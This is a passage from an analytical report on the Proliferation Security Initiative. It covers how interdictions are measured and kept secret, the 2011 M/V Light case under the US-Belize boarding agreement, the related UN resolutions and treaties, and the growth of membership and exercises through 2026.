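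The Defense Department partly accepted this recommendation, but the State Department rejected it, saying that the PSI must not "grade" its participants because they had joined voluntarily and had very different capabilities. That worry is reasonable for a coalition that cannot compel anyone to stay, but GAO had asked the American agencies to assess their own activities.

A count of seizures would miss some of the help that a network like the PSI can provide. In one small example from the 2012 audit, Colombia's national police asked the FBI for PSI-related training in 2011, but the FBI did not have the money. It used its PSI contacts to put the Colombians in touch with Spanish police, who had already scheduled suitable training for Latin American countries. An agency could record this kind of help without revealing secrets.

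According to GAO's follow-up on its 2012 recommendations, both departments said that Critical Capabilities and Practices, a shared collection of tools and lessons for PSI countries, could serve as the framework GAO wanted. The State Department still believed that performance measures were not possible. GAO accepted that the department had considered them and closed the recommendation as implemented. Meanwhile, in 2015, Congress had ended the annual PSI reporting requirement created in 2007.

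### Why a count of seizures says little

The officials who spoke to GAO in 2012 had a good argument against counting interdictions. A rise in the number could mean that governments had become better at finding cargoes, that smugglers were sending more of them, or that the threat of seizure had failed to deter anyone.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shipments attempted | 40 | 200 | 10 |
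| Shipments stopped | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Of these, would have been stopped anyway | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Stopped because of the coalition | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Shipments that got through | 30 | 180 | 5 |

In the second year the coalition could truthfully announce that interdictions had doubled, but six times as many shipments got through as in the first year, and the coalition was responsible for only two of the interdictions, down from six. In the third year interdictions fell by three-quarters, which would look like failure in a press release, although only five shipments reached their buyers.

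Even the complete table leaves out deterrence. Attempts fell from 200 to 10 between the second and third years. Smugglers may have given up because they feared the coalition, in which case its greatest effect was to deter shipments. But the main customer may also have finished buying what it needed, in which case the coalition had nothing to do with the fall.

The public has had, at most, rough versions of the second row. Governments rarely learn how many shipments smugglers attempted, unless a country later opens its programme to inspection, as Libya did. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the coalition, but it would help narrow the range of plausible answers to know whether a state had refused similar requests before it endorsed the Statement, or whether it seized a cargo under a law it passed afterwards.

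The officials whom the National Institute for Public Policy interviewed all believed that the PSI had a powerful deterrent effect. They were well placed to know about individual cases, but they had also worked on the initiative. They also said that smugglers had adapted by avoiding the ports and waters of PSI states, taking care to fly a flag, trying not to use carriers from countries with ship-boarding agreements, and increasingly sending their most sensitive goods by air. These changes would reduce interdictions at sea even if total traffic did not fall.

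### Secrecy and accountability

Officials give several reasons for not publishing more. One is that details could expose the intelligence sources that led to a shipment. Joseph added, in remarks reported in Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure* (2006), that discretion gives smugglers "less insight into steps they can take to evade detection". Rood said some countries find it easier to act "if the results will not be publicized".

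The first two reasons justify hiding how governments found a cargo, but they are weaker grounds for hiding that an interdiction took place. A buyer whose centrifuge parts never arrive already knows that something went wrong. He may not know whether an informer, an intercepted call or a customs inspection was responsible, and that is the information worth protecting. Smugglers also needed no secret information for much of the adaptation that the institute's interviewees described, because public announcements showed which states had endorsed the Statement or signed boarding agreements.

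Rood's reason may remain valid longer than the others, because a government can still fear its neighbour's anger after an intelligence source has gone. It is a good reason to withhold the names of countries, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of interdictions or the kinds of goods involved.

The US government said that it could not discuss specific accomplishments, but it made an exception for the BBC China, as the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective* noted. It had sound reasons to do so, since Libya had by then renounced its programme. But people who hear mainly about the most impressive interdiction will tend to overestimate the others.

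The public has reasons to want more than a list of successes. Interdiction can mean searching private ships and seizing private property on the basis of intelligence the owner cannot see. The official totals leave out searches that found nothing and requests that another government refused, so outsiders cannot judge how often the intelligence was wrong or how often participants kept their promises.

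Secrecy also does not explain why the agencies failed to measure results for their own use. GAO has produced a classified report on the PSI and could do so again. Much of what it asked for in 2012, such as whether training led to new laws, was not secret.

### What governments could release

The 2008 briefing paper is a useful precedent. For cases between one and just over three years old, it listed the month, the goods, the destination, the action and usually the legal basis, mostly without naming the countries that acted. Governments could publish a similar summary every year, after a fixed delay and using one definition of a PSI interdiction. The summary should state whether the authorities seized the goods, returned them or let them go. Readers might be able to identify a partner by combining details, so a government might have to leave out a case or describe it more vaguely.

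The United States could also publish how often it has asked to board ships under its agreements with flag states and how often those states have consented. In 2006 an official refused to tell Arms Control Today whether the agreements had ever helped intercept a weapons cargo. A combined figure for all the agreements over several years would not identify a ship or flag state unless the number was very small.

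Estimates of how many shipments smugglers attempted are harder to release, because they reveal how much intelligence agencies can see. Auditors with security clearance could examine the estimates and publish a sentence on whether the share of shipments getting through appeared to be rising or falling. That judgement would be rough, but it would be closer to what the public needs to know than another total.

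The most useful evidence on the BBC China would be the messages the four governments exchanged in the autumn of 2003. The ship, port, supplier and buyer have been public for more than two decades, and officials could redact anything that could still identify a source. If Germany's reply cites the Statement, supporters would have evidence from 2003 instead of a 2009 interview. The reply would still not prove how Germany would have answered in August 2003, before the Statement existed.

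## The M/V Light, 2011, and the binding law behind a voluntary coalition

### Four refusals at sea

In June 2011 American officials, who usually did not discuss interdictions publicly, told reporters that a cargo ship, the M/V Light, had recently turned back to North Korea. The ship had North Korean owners and a North Korean crew but was registered in Belize, which had endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles. The officials linked the Light to earlier arms exports and suspected that it had been carrying missile parts to Burma (Myanmar) on this voyage. UN sanctions forbade North Korea to export such parts.

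Belize gave the United States permission to search the ship. On 26 May the destroyer McCampbell caught up with it in international waters south of Shanghai and asked to board, and the crew refused four times. According to a New York Times story reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *M/V Light returns to DPRK* (2011), the White House would not board by force because it feared a firefight that might spread to the Korean peninsula. Officials also had no proof of what was in the containers, and one worried that North Korea was luring the Americans into a raid that would find nothing. In 2009 India had inspected a North Korean ship that was supposedly taking reactor equipment to Burma and found a legal cargo.

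The destroyer followed the Light down the Chinese coast while American diplomats approached the countries ahead of it. Officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, including one from Burma, were already visiting Washington. On 27 May Gary Samore, President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, showed them a picture of the ship and reminded them of the UN rules on inspecting North Korean cargo. The Burmese official objected to the accusation. Singapore and Malaysia reportedly promised to detain the ship if it docked, according to *Maritime Counter-Proliferation* (2011), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A few days later the Light stopped, turned round and went home.

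No foreign official ever inspected the cargo, and the destination is uncertain. The New York Times named Burma, but Samore said the destination wasn't clear (Almeida, 2011, *North Korea Keeps Silent on Ship's Turnaround*). North Korean diplomats told the Americans that the ship was taking industrial chemicals to Bangladesh. Samore said the Light was heading for the Strait of Malacca and may have turned back because the North Korean government doubted it could get past Malaysia and Singapore. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korean ship thwarted on way to Burma (Myanmar)* adds that the ship might also have needed to refuel there. Both explanations are guesses about the government's motives, since it made no public comment.

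### The Kang Nam 1, two years earlier

In June 2009, the US destroyer John McCain had followed a North Korean freighter, the Kang Nam 1, which Washington suspected of taking conventional arms to Burma. Like the Light, the freighter went home without being boarded. But it flew North Korea's own flag, so the only government that could have consented to a search was the one suspected of sending the arms.

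The result was the same whether or not the US Navy had permission to board, which suggests that the risk of inspection in port mattered more than the risk of boarding at sea. However, two cases are weak evidence, and Belize's consent may have put extra pressure on the Light.

*U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship*, Crail's 2011 report for Arms Control Today, gives better evidence that flags mattered to North Korea. Crail had obtained an unreleased report by the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The panel found that only a fraction of North Korean cargo ships sailed under a foreign flag, and inferred that Pyongyang saw its own flag as "the best available protection against boarding on the high seas". It also found that North Korea rarely used its own ships for illicit deliveries, and relied instead on foreign-owned ships and on aircraft. If the panel was right, the threat of boarding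 changed how North Korea smuggled but may not have reduced the amount it smuggled.

### Whether turning back counts

The Light episode was an interdiction if the term includes pressing a ship to turn back. Samore called it "definitely a win". Belcher (2011) took a stricter view in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a working paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, writing that the United States "did not interdict for political reasons", but she still counted the episode in the PSI's favour.

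The Light was probably carrying something illegal, but nobody has shown it. Crail reports that Mark Toner, the State Department's spokesman, argued that the captain's refusals and the ship's retreat confirmed the suspicions. But whatever the cargo, a North Korean captain might refuse an American search, and an owner who expected foreign officials to detain his ship would have a reason to call it home. The ship's record is stronger evidence, as is the fact that an honest shipper of chemicals could have accepted a search in Singapore and then continued to Bangladesh. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the case among the PSI's successes and describes the ship as carrying missile technology, although nobody searched it.

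Any missiles on board also went back to their supplier, which is partly why RSIS called the operation only a "qualified success". Suspected missile parts had reached Burma the year before, when American officials were too late to act. An accurate record of interdictions would list the Light as a shipment turned back with its cargo unknown, separately from seizures like the one from the BBC China.

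### Who could have acted, and where

On the high seas, only Belize could authorise a search of the Light, either by its own officers or by those of another state.

If the ship had shown no flag, any warship could have boarded it to establish whether it had a nationality. But Dunne (2013), a former head of counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority, pointed out in a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that checking a ship's nationality hardly justifies searching its hold. He was writing about the So San, which Spain had boarded to check its nationality. If a ship turns out to have no nationality, no flag state can object, but the boarding state still needs a law that allows it to seize the cargo.

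Nearer the coast, Malaysia or Singapore could have tried to stop the ship in its territorial sea, but the right of innocent passage would have been an obstacle. According to Dunne, only some governments hold that a coastal state may pass laws that let it stop a weapons cargo in passage. The law of the sea protects passage even more strongly in straits used for international navigation, such as Malacca, so Malaysia or Singapore would have had trouble justifying a stop there, even if the North Koreans feared one.

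In port, the local authorities would have had a much stronger legal basis to act, though even there they need suitable laws. Dunne distinguishes cargo that stays on board during a port call from cargo unloaded for transfer to another ship. Customs officers have more time to find unloaded goods, and usually more power over them. Many states can act on cargo that stays on board only if they have grounds to believe it breaks UN sanctions. In some countries the customs authority must also pay the costs if a search finds nothing illegal, which makes officials reluctant to act on a tip.

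The seizures of that period fit this pattern. Almeida reports that in 2009 the United Arab Emirates detained a ship carrying North Korean arms and Thailand grounded a cargo plane carrying missile parts. Both governments acted on their own territory.

### Eleven agreements and a two-hour clock

Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 flag states. The Congressional Research Service lists Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia in 2004; Croatia, Cyprus and Belize in 2005; Malta and Mongolia in 2007; the Bahamas in 2008; and Antigua and Barbuda and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2010. American negotiators modelled the agreements on existing ones against drug smuggling, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements*.

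The choice of partners made sense because Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the three largest registers by tonnage. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2012 study of arms, dual-use goods and narcotics smuggled by sea under flags of convenience. The five leading flags in the study were Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras, and all but Honduras have an agreement.

Belize signed on 4 August 2005, and its agreement entered into force on 19 October. The text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005). It works in both directions, but in practice the American navy and coast guard are far more likely to be asking. For a suspect ship in international waters, the steps are as follows:

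1. The United States asks Belize's coast guard to confirm that the ship is Belizean and to authorise a search. The request should give the ship's name, position and ports, and the reason for suspicion. If the Americans ask by telephone, they must confirm in writing within two hours.
2. Belize acknowledges the request within two hours of receiving it.
3. Belize answers within two hours of that acknowledgement. It can search the ship itself, let the Americans do so, join them, or refuse. It can also ask for more information or more time.
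4. If Belize does not answer in time, the United States must contact it to find out why. If the Americans cannot reach anyone, they may board to check the ship's papers. If they are satisfied that the ship is Belizean, they may treat Belize as having authorised a search.
5. If the search finds suspect cargo, the Americans may, with Belize's authorisation, hold the ship until Belize tells them what they may do next. Belize keeps the right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew.

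Belize should therefore answer within four hours of the request, but the agreement does not limit how much extra time it can ask for. Liberia and Panama accepted stricter terms. If either does not answer a request within two hours, it is deemed to have consented, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Belize agreement also has a gap, because it excludes ships on one party's register that are under bareboat charter (hired without a crew) in a third country.

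Belize promised to answer boarding requests quickly but kept the right to refuse them, which makes the agreement less intrusive than critics might expect. Under the Statement of Interdiction Principles, states should consider such requests seriously. The agreement adds a deadline, a phone line that must be staffed at all hours, and rules for what follows.

Those rules allow boarding parties to carry arms and, as a last resort, to use reasonable force when someone obstructs them. Once Belize had consented, the crew's four refusals were therefore probably not a legal obstacle, unless Belize had attached unpublished conditions. The United States had obtained authority through its treaty but decided that using it was too dangerous. Samore confirmed in VOA's *US Stops North Korean Ship on Suspected Burma Mission* that the Americans did not board by force because they were unsure of the cargo.

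The public cannot tell whether this is typical. Dunne found no published count of boardings under the 11 agreements and no assessment of how well they work. He also noted that the United States was the only member of the Operational Experts Group to have signed such agreements. Belcher reports that Britain considered signing some but decided the American ones were enough. The coalition's fastest way to get a flag state's consent is therefore to ask through the United States.

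### What the Security Council demanded

Members of the United Nations must carry out the Security Council's decisions, but the Council also makes requests. It usually uses "decides" to impose a binding duty and "calls upon" to encourage action.

| Resolution | What states must do | What the Council encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 1540, April 2004 (all states) | Adopt and enforce laws against the spread of WMD, including controls on exports, transit and trans-shipment | Take "cooperative action" against trafficking |
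| 1874, June 2009 (North Korea) | Seize banned goods found in an inspection; as flag state, send a suspect ship to port if they refuse a search at sea | Inspect suspect cargo on their territory, and suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent |
| 1929, June 2010 (Iran) | Seize banned goods found in an inspection | Inspect suspect cargo on their territory, and cooperate with searches at sea that the flag state has allowed |

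Resolution 1540 is the broadest of the three, obliging every state to have the kind of laws that the PSI only asks its participants to "work to strengthen". It is also the least useful to a captain trying to stop a ship, because it gives nobody the right to do so. The Council removed the word "interdict" from an American draft after China objected.

Under Resolution 1874, a flag state that refuses a search on the high seas must direct the ship to a convenient port, where the local authorities can inspect it. North Korea was the flag state of the Kang Nam 1, so it had a legal duty to send its own ship for inspection. The Security Council did not authorise anyone to enforce that duty at sea.

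Dunne says Resolution 1929 required the inspection of Iranian cargo, but the Council used the weaker phrase "calls upon". The resolution's current status is disputed, since Russia and China reject the claim that it came back into force in September 2025.

The sanctions made the greatest difference to seizure. In 2002 the United States said that it had no clear authority to keep the So San's missiles. Since 2006 the Council has banned North Korea from exporting such missiles, and a state that finds them must now seize them. Dunne notes that the resolutions bind governments rather than shipping companies. A customs officer can therefore enforce a ban only if his country has written it into law.

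The Council solved the problem only for cargoes to and from particular countries. If neither the seller nor the buyer of a missile shipment were under sanctions, a warship that found the missiles might still have to let them go, as in 2002.

### Crimes at sea and in the air

Two treaties address that wider problem by making the transport a crime, whoever the buyer is. The first is the SUA Protocol, which amends a 1988 convention against violence at sea (SUA is short for "suppression of unlawful acts"). States adopted the protocol on 14 October 2005, and it entered into force on 28 July 2010. It prohibits unlawfully and knowingly shipping a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It also prohibits shipping equipment that contributes significantly to making or delivering one, if the person shipping it intends that use.

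The intent requirement could be a serious obstacle in a case like the Light. Burma might have wanted short-range missiles for conventional warheads, and a prosecutor would have to show otherwise. The Belize agreement is easier to apply at the moment of boarding because it requires only reasonable grounds to suspect that a ship is illicitly carrying weapons of mass destruction, delivery systems or related materials.

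The protocol also has a boarding procedure, which resembles the one in the American agreements and still depends on the flag state's consent. Parties must respond to requests as quickly as possible, and they may declare in advance that four hours without a reply will count as permission.

In July 2011, almost six years after the protocol's adoption, Belcher counted only 13 parties to it, with about 7 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. More have joined since, but the early figure shows how long a treaty can take to matter. By contrast, the United States had signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands by the end of 2004, the year after it announced the PSI. Some of the PSI's leading participants were slow to join the protocol. Dunne found in 2013 that not all members of the Operational Experts Group had signed it and that fewer had ratified it.

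The second treaty is the Beijing Convention of September 2010, which deals with civil aviation and entered into force on 1 July 2018. It requires parties to criminalize the unlawful transport of such weapons and materials by air. It has no equivalent of the protocol's boarding procedure, and a state still has no right to force down a foreign civil aircraft in international airspace because of its cargo. According to Belcher, officials said relationships formed through the PSI helped them negotiate the convention.

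### Whether the coalition bends the law of the sea

Critics have long feared that the PSI would weaken freedom of navigation. One critic, quoted by Dunne, said it was "stretching if not breaking the limits of existing international law". China also objected on legal grounds.

The more sophisticated worry is that repeated practice could change the law. Much of the law of the sea is customary and grows out of what states do in the belief that the law allows it. If powerful navies regularly stopped ships without consent and few governments protested, such stops could in time become lawful.

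According to Belcher, John Bolton apparently favoured in 2003 interdicting ships on the high seas without the flag state's permission, which might have created new customary law over the years. Other American officials and many allies strongly opposed this, and the participants wrote into the Statement that they would act consistently with international law.

Dunne replies that the critics ignore this commitment, which he considers one of the clearest in the text. He also notes that Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, publicly praised the PSI and never suggested that it was illegal. Neither point settles whether the PSI is legal, because Annan's approval was not a court ruling and states that promise to obey the law may still break it, especially when they disagree about what it permits.

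US conduct in the two North Korean cases is better evidence. The United States had no consent to board the Kang Nam 1 and did not board it, and it asked Belize for permission before approaching the Light. Asking for permission strengthens the old rule because it acknowledges that permission is necessary, and the 11 agreements do the same. But officials chose to discuss these two operations, and the So San case shows that a government can rely on disputed facts about a ship's flag.

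Another criticism is that participants can lawfully end a voyage without anyone having proved anything about the cargo. A destroyer may follow a freighter across the open sea while a port announces that it will detain the ship. North Korea's record and the UN sanctions made such pressure easier to defend in the case of the Light. Against a country under no sanctions, it would look much more like a private embargo, and under the Statement, the participants involved choose the target.

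### How much of the PSI is treaty-free

Belcher calls the result a "hybrid regime", a political pledge supported by binding agreements. The binding part contributed a great deal in the case of the Light. Belize could consent because international law gives a flag state authority over its ships, and it did so under a treaty that specified whom each side should contact and how quickly to respond. Samore's argument to the Southeast Asian governments relied on a Security Council resolution. Malaysia, one of the two countries whose ports seemed to worry the North Koreans, had not even endorsed the Statement.

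Belcher argues that the pledge made the bilateral agreements easier to obtain, and that American officials deliberately sought it first. They began with allies whom they trusted to keep a promise, then negotiated binding terms with flag states whose cooperation they needed but could not take for granted. The founders considered making those agreements part of the PSI but decided to leave them to the United States.

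The PSI therefore does without a treaty mainly in how states join it and plan together. A government can endorse the Statement quickly, but its officials need separate legal authority to open a container. In port, that authority is usually national law, often backed by a UN resolution. On the high seas, it is the flag state's consent. An endorsing state can also stop cooperating at any time, whereas Belize would have to give the United States a year's written notice to end its boarding agreement.

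## South Korea's endorsement in 2009 and the growth from 11 states to 116

### An observer for more than five years

South Korea took more than five years to endorse the PSI's principles, even though they would place no legal duty on it. Until May 2009 it followed the PSI only as an observer. According to Kim (2009), whose opinion article *Long Overdue Step* welcomed the endorsement, President Roh Moo-hyun's government turned down repeated American requests to do more because it feared aggravating North Korea. The fear was reasonable, since the founders had named North Korea as a state of particular concern and a coalition that stopped North Korean ships might well do so close to South Korea's coast.

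Roh's successor, Lee Myung-bak, nearly endorsed the Statement in April 2009. North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April, which it said had put a satellite into orbit, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch about a week later. South Korea's foreign minister, Yu Myung-hwan, then said he would recommend full participation to Lee, and The Korea Times (2009) reported that an announcement could come within a day.

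South Korea's endorsement took another six weeks. Crail (2009), in *N. Korean Nuclear Test Prompts Global Rebuke*, attributes the delay to apparent divisions within the government and worry about the North's reaction. Fox News' *South Korea Joins U.S.-Led Anti-Proliferation Program After North Holds Nuclear Test* mentions a surprise offer of dialogue from Pyongyang. The North had also warned that it would treat full participation as a declaration of war.

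North Korea tested its second nuclear device on 25 May, and Seoul announced its endorsement the next day. Yu told the National Assembly that the test proved the danger of proliferation had grown, and that joining was South Korea's "duty as a member of the international community". An official quoted in another report by The Korea Times (2009) said more bluntly that Seoul had waited for the sake of relations with the North and no longer had a reason to wait.

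The foreign minister had been ready to recommend endorsement in mid-April, so the test probably affected when South Korea endorsed the initiative more than whether it did. The test also weakened the case for waiting, because South Korea's restraint had not stopped the North from testing.

Seoul's practical aims were modest. A South Korean diplomat told Crail that the government was prepared to inspect suspect shipments but mainly wanted to deter North Korea from using the South's territory to sell or acquire sensitive technology. South Korea could pursue that aim with its own port and customs powers.

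### Pyongyang's threats and Seoul's slow start

On 27 May the North Korean army's mission at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, called the endorsement "a declaration of war", Kyodo reported. The army said it no longer considered itself bound by the 1953 armistice and would respond militarily to any attempt to inspect its ships. According to DefenceTalk, it also refused to guarantee the legal status of five South Korean islands near the disputed sea border, or the safety of American and South Korean ships in the area. The North and South Korean navies had fought there in 1999 and 2002, and analysts thought limited clashes might follow.

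The endorsement gave South Korea no new powers, so Pyongyang was reacting to the signal that Seoul would now openly side with a coalition targeting North Korea. But the North's most specific threat concerned the inspection of its ships, so Seoul could endorse the Statement without testing that threat.

South Korea moved cautiously at first. A leaked American cable from August 2009, published by Scoop, describes a workshop at which South Korean officials asked to join the Operational Experts Group (OEG) and to be trained in boarding ships, judging which cargoes were risky and recognising weapons-related equipment. The director general who opened the workshop called participation a symbol of an upgraded alliance with the United States. But *Seoul to participate in anti-proliferation campaign for WMDs* (Jung, 2010) reports that by May 2010 South Korea had provided resources to allied forces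 but had still not taken a full part in PSI training.

This changed after the South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, killing dozens of sailors. South Korean investigators concluded that North Korea had torpedoed it, which Pyongyang denied. In May the defence minister, Kim Tae-young, announced that the navy would join an Australian-hosted PSI exercise in September and lead one of its own later in the year. At the same press conference he closed South Korea's territorial waters to North Korean ships and threatened to remove any that entered. *Seoul seeks to expand role in anti-proliferation drill* (Lee, 2010) cites an official as saying that joining the OEG was also part of the response to the sinking.

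South Korea hosted its first exercise, Eastern Endeavor 10, off Busan on 13 and 14 October 2010. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Experts meet ahead of naval drills in South Korea* reported 15 states at the opening seminar, but only South Korea, the United States, Japan and Australia took part in the drill at sea. South Korean officials differed on whether the exercise targeted particular countries. One told Jung (2010), in *NK ship interdiction exercise to be held next week off Busan*, that it was meant to stop the spread of weapons by "rogue states, such as North Korea". Others stressed that it did not target any particular country, according to Herman (2010), in *South Korea Leads Maritime Training on Intercepting Illegal Weapons*.

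The Diplomat's *Stepping Up Over N. Korea and WMD* (2010) reported that North Korea's state media called the PSI exercise a military provocation and "an open declaration of war against us". It was at least the second time in 17 months that Pyongyang had used that phrase about the PSI.

South Korea has since become one of the coalition's most active participants. It hosted further exercises in 2012, 2019 and 2023, an OEG meeting in September 2012, and the PSI's 20th-anniversary meeting on 30 May 2023.

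The nuclear test and the sinking each pushed Seoul further into the PSI. The coalition did not require Seoul to endorse the initiative or later take a larger role, but it made both easy. Endorsing took only a public announcement, and Seoul could then do very little for a year without breaking any promise. When it wanted a larger role, it joined an existing planning group.

### Why the published totals differ

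News organisations gave different counts of the states South Korea was joining. The Christian Science Monitor's *Emboldened North Korea pushes neighbors to seek self-defense* described a group of 94 nations. Trend counted South Korea as the 95th member, while Yonhap, quoted in Dunya News' *South Korea hosts multi-national maritime drill*, later called it the 96th. The Los Angeles Times' *3 N. Korean missile tests reported* mentioned 100 other nations, apparently rounding up.

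The table below gives the totals over time. The totals for October 2003 and June 2006 are round numbers, so they are harder to check than the later ones.

| Date | Endorsing states | Remarks |
|---|---:|---|
| September 2003 | 11 | The founders |
| October 2003 | Over 50 | One month after the Statement |
| June 2006 | Over 75 | |
| May 2009 | About 95 | South Korea endorses |
| November 2010 | 98 | 97 countries and the Holy See |
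| April 2014 | 103 | Malaysia endorses |
| June 2018 | 106 | 105 countries and the Holy See |
| June 2023 | 106 | 20th anniversary |
| March 2024 | 112 | Benin, Equatorial Guinea, Ghana, Madagascar, Togo and Zambia |
| August 2024 | 114 | The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau |
| October 2024 | 115 | Tonga |
| March 2025 | 116 | Nigeria |
| November 2026 | 116 | No further additions |

The Holy See accounts for some of the differences between totals. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service counted 105 countries and added the Holy See separately, while the *Proliferation Security Initiative Asia-Pacific Exercise Rotation Joint Statement* (2018), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave the total simply as 105 countries. The current total of 116 includes the Holy See, so 115 of the 193 UN members, or about 60 percent, have endorsed the Statement.

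Others come from old lists. One version of the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* has 113 names and lacks Guinea-Bissau, Tonga and Nigeria. The fuller version (2024) has all 116 but is dated 19 November 2024, four months before Nigeria endorsed the initiative. Someone evidently added Nigeria without changing the date.

Membership can also change while the total stays the same. Miller (2023), in *Proliferation Security Initiative's 20th Anniversary and High-Level Political Meeting*, put the number of participants at 106, the same as five years earlier. Russia, which joined in 2004, is missing from the current list. If the 2018 total still included Russia, at least one other state must have joined by 2023 to keep the total at 106.

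The coalition grew mostly in its early years, reaching about 95 states in less than six years. It added roughly 11 more over the next nine years, then had no net growth between 2018 and 2023. Ten states joined between early 2024 and March 2025.

Europe has the most entries on the current list, with 47 counting Turkey, Cyprus, the Caucasus and the Holy See. The Americas and Asia outside the Middle East have 17 each, and the Middle East and the Pacific have ten each. Africa has 15 of its 54 states on the list, nine of which joined in the latest burst.

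### How Marrakesh and Sydney brought states in

The recent African endorsements began with a meeting that Morocco and the United States co-hosted in Marrakesh from 31 January to 2 February 2024. The hosts issued a declaration on the danger of weapons trafficking in Africa and encouraged other governments in the region to endorse the Statement. Six states announced their accession in connection with the meeting, according to MAP, the Moroccan news agency. The Gambia followed, and Guinea-Bissau's endorsement in August brought the number of African endorsers to 14, according to Panafrican News Agency's *Guinea-Bissau endorses Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024).

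Having an African government as one of the hosts probably helped. Guinea-Bissau sent its endorsement to Morocco instead of Washington, and some governments may find it easier to join an American initiative through a neighbour.

Tonga endorsed the initiative after its officials took part in Pacific Protector, an exercise that Australia hosted in Sydney from 24 to 27 September 2024. The US Department of State welcomed it as the 115th endorsing state on 11 October in *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024). Nigeria informed the United States directly of its decision to endorse, after what *Nigeria endorses PSI to prevent weapons of mass destruction* (2025) calls "sustained engagement" between the two governments.

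All ten endorsements followed a meeting, an exercise or bilateral diplomacy. These events may not have persuaded anyone, since governments already inclined to endorse are more likely to send delegations. Few foreign ministries would make that choice during a three-day conference, so some of the six had probably decided before they arrived in Marrakesh. Even then, the meeting helped by giving officials a deadline and ministers an occasion to announce the endorsement, which may be enough to get a low-priority decision made.

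The ten can also contribute to the coalition in different ways. Zambia is landlocked, so it can act only against cargoes on its own land or in its airspace. Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Benin are neighbours on the Gulf of Guinea, where a smuggler refused by one port might try the next. Their shared commitment is therefore more useful than the same commitment from four scattered states, provided that their customs services carry it out.

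### From 40 exercises in six years to one annual rotation

Participants held 40 exercises in the PSI's first six years, and the United States hosted 11 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*. The original 11 states continued to host a disproportionate share as the coalition grew.

The pace of exercises then fell. A chart in the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* lists one host a year for most of the period from 2009, two in 2012 and none in 2011. The chart is incomplete, since it omits the exercise that Australia planned for September 2010 and a 14-state tabletop exercise in Miami in January 2014, recorded by NTI. But a few omissions would not explain a fall from seven exercises a year to one or two.

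Initiative fatigue is a likely cause of the decline in exercises. Governments launch many security schemes, and the same few specialists in customs, defence and foreign ministries must staff them all. Governments also turn to other matters after a launch. But fewer exercises don't necessarily make participants less able to stop a cargo, because they learned things in the early exercises that they didn't need to be taught again. The decline alone doesn't show whether fatigue or this earlier learning matters more.

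The United States, New Zealand, Singapore, Australia, Japan and South Korea have kept the Asia-Pacific exercises going since 2014 by taking turns to host one a year. No country has had to host more often than every four years. They missed only 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. New Zealand contributed only three people to the 2021 exercise in Singapore, all of them virtually, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information* (2026).

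Much of the training at sea has hardly changed. In New Zealand's Maru exercise of 2008, a multinational force intercepted a merchant ship in the gulf outside Auckland, searched it and escorted it into port for officials to inspect the containers, according to Pioneer's *RSN in Maritime Interdiction Exercise* (2008). VOA's Korean-language report *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살상무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조* (2026) describes a similar scenario in Maru 26, held in November 2026. The New Zealand navy, helped by the US Coast Guard, Australian forces and New Zealand customs, intercepted a suspect ship in Auckland's harbour, and officials then rehearsed what to do once it had docked. VOA reports that 150 experts from 30 countries attended. Singapore is due to host the next exercise in 2027.

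The discussions ashore have changed more. Japan hosted Pacific Shield 25 in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. The participants' *APER Joint Statement* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) linked its tabletop exercise to newer methods of proliferation, including cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", meaning designs, software or expertise passed on without shipping anything. Naval boarding cannot stop these methods, and port inspections help little.

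### Breadth and depth

Pacific Shield 25 drew experts from 26 countries, fewer than a quarter of the number that had endorsed the Statement. The exercise was regional, so countries such as Paraguay or Iceland had little reason to send anyone. The PSI's worldwide meetings are a better measure of participation. *Proliferation Security Initiative Meeting Held in Washington, D.C* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that officials from the United States and 70 partner states attended one in January 2016. About 105 states had endorsed the Statement by then, so roughly a third did not attend, even though the meeting involved only discussion.

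Even fewer states take part in the practical work. About 20 belong to the Operational Experts Group (OEG). The forces at sea in Pacific Shield 25 came from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States, the same four countries as in the 2010 Busan drill, although about 20 more states had endorsed the initiative between the two exercises.

There is a serious argument for easy entry. A government that endorses the Statement can no longer say that other countries' weapons shipments don't concern it, and a partner that needs help can remind it of its promise, as happened in Berlin in 2003 if the German official's account is right. Many states would never have negotiated a treaty on the subject, and some that join for appearances may do more later, as South Korea did. The list now includes Yemen and Libya, the buyers in the So San and BBC China cases, although their endorsements don't prove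 much about what officials there would do today.

The objection is that the number of endorsing states suggests more cooperation than exists. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service called the requirements for participation "fairly weak". It attributed this partly to early worries about sovereignty and free passage and partly to Washington's wish to keep the arrangement informal. The State Department had also set a target for endorsements, which gave American diplomats a reason to collect them even if little cooperation followed. Governments don't have to renew their endorsements, and Afghanistan is still on the list although in 2021 the Taliban overthrew the government that had endorsed the initiative.

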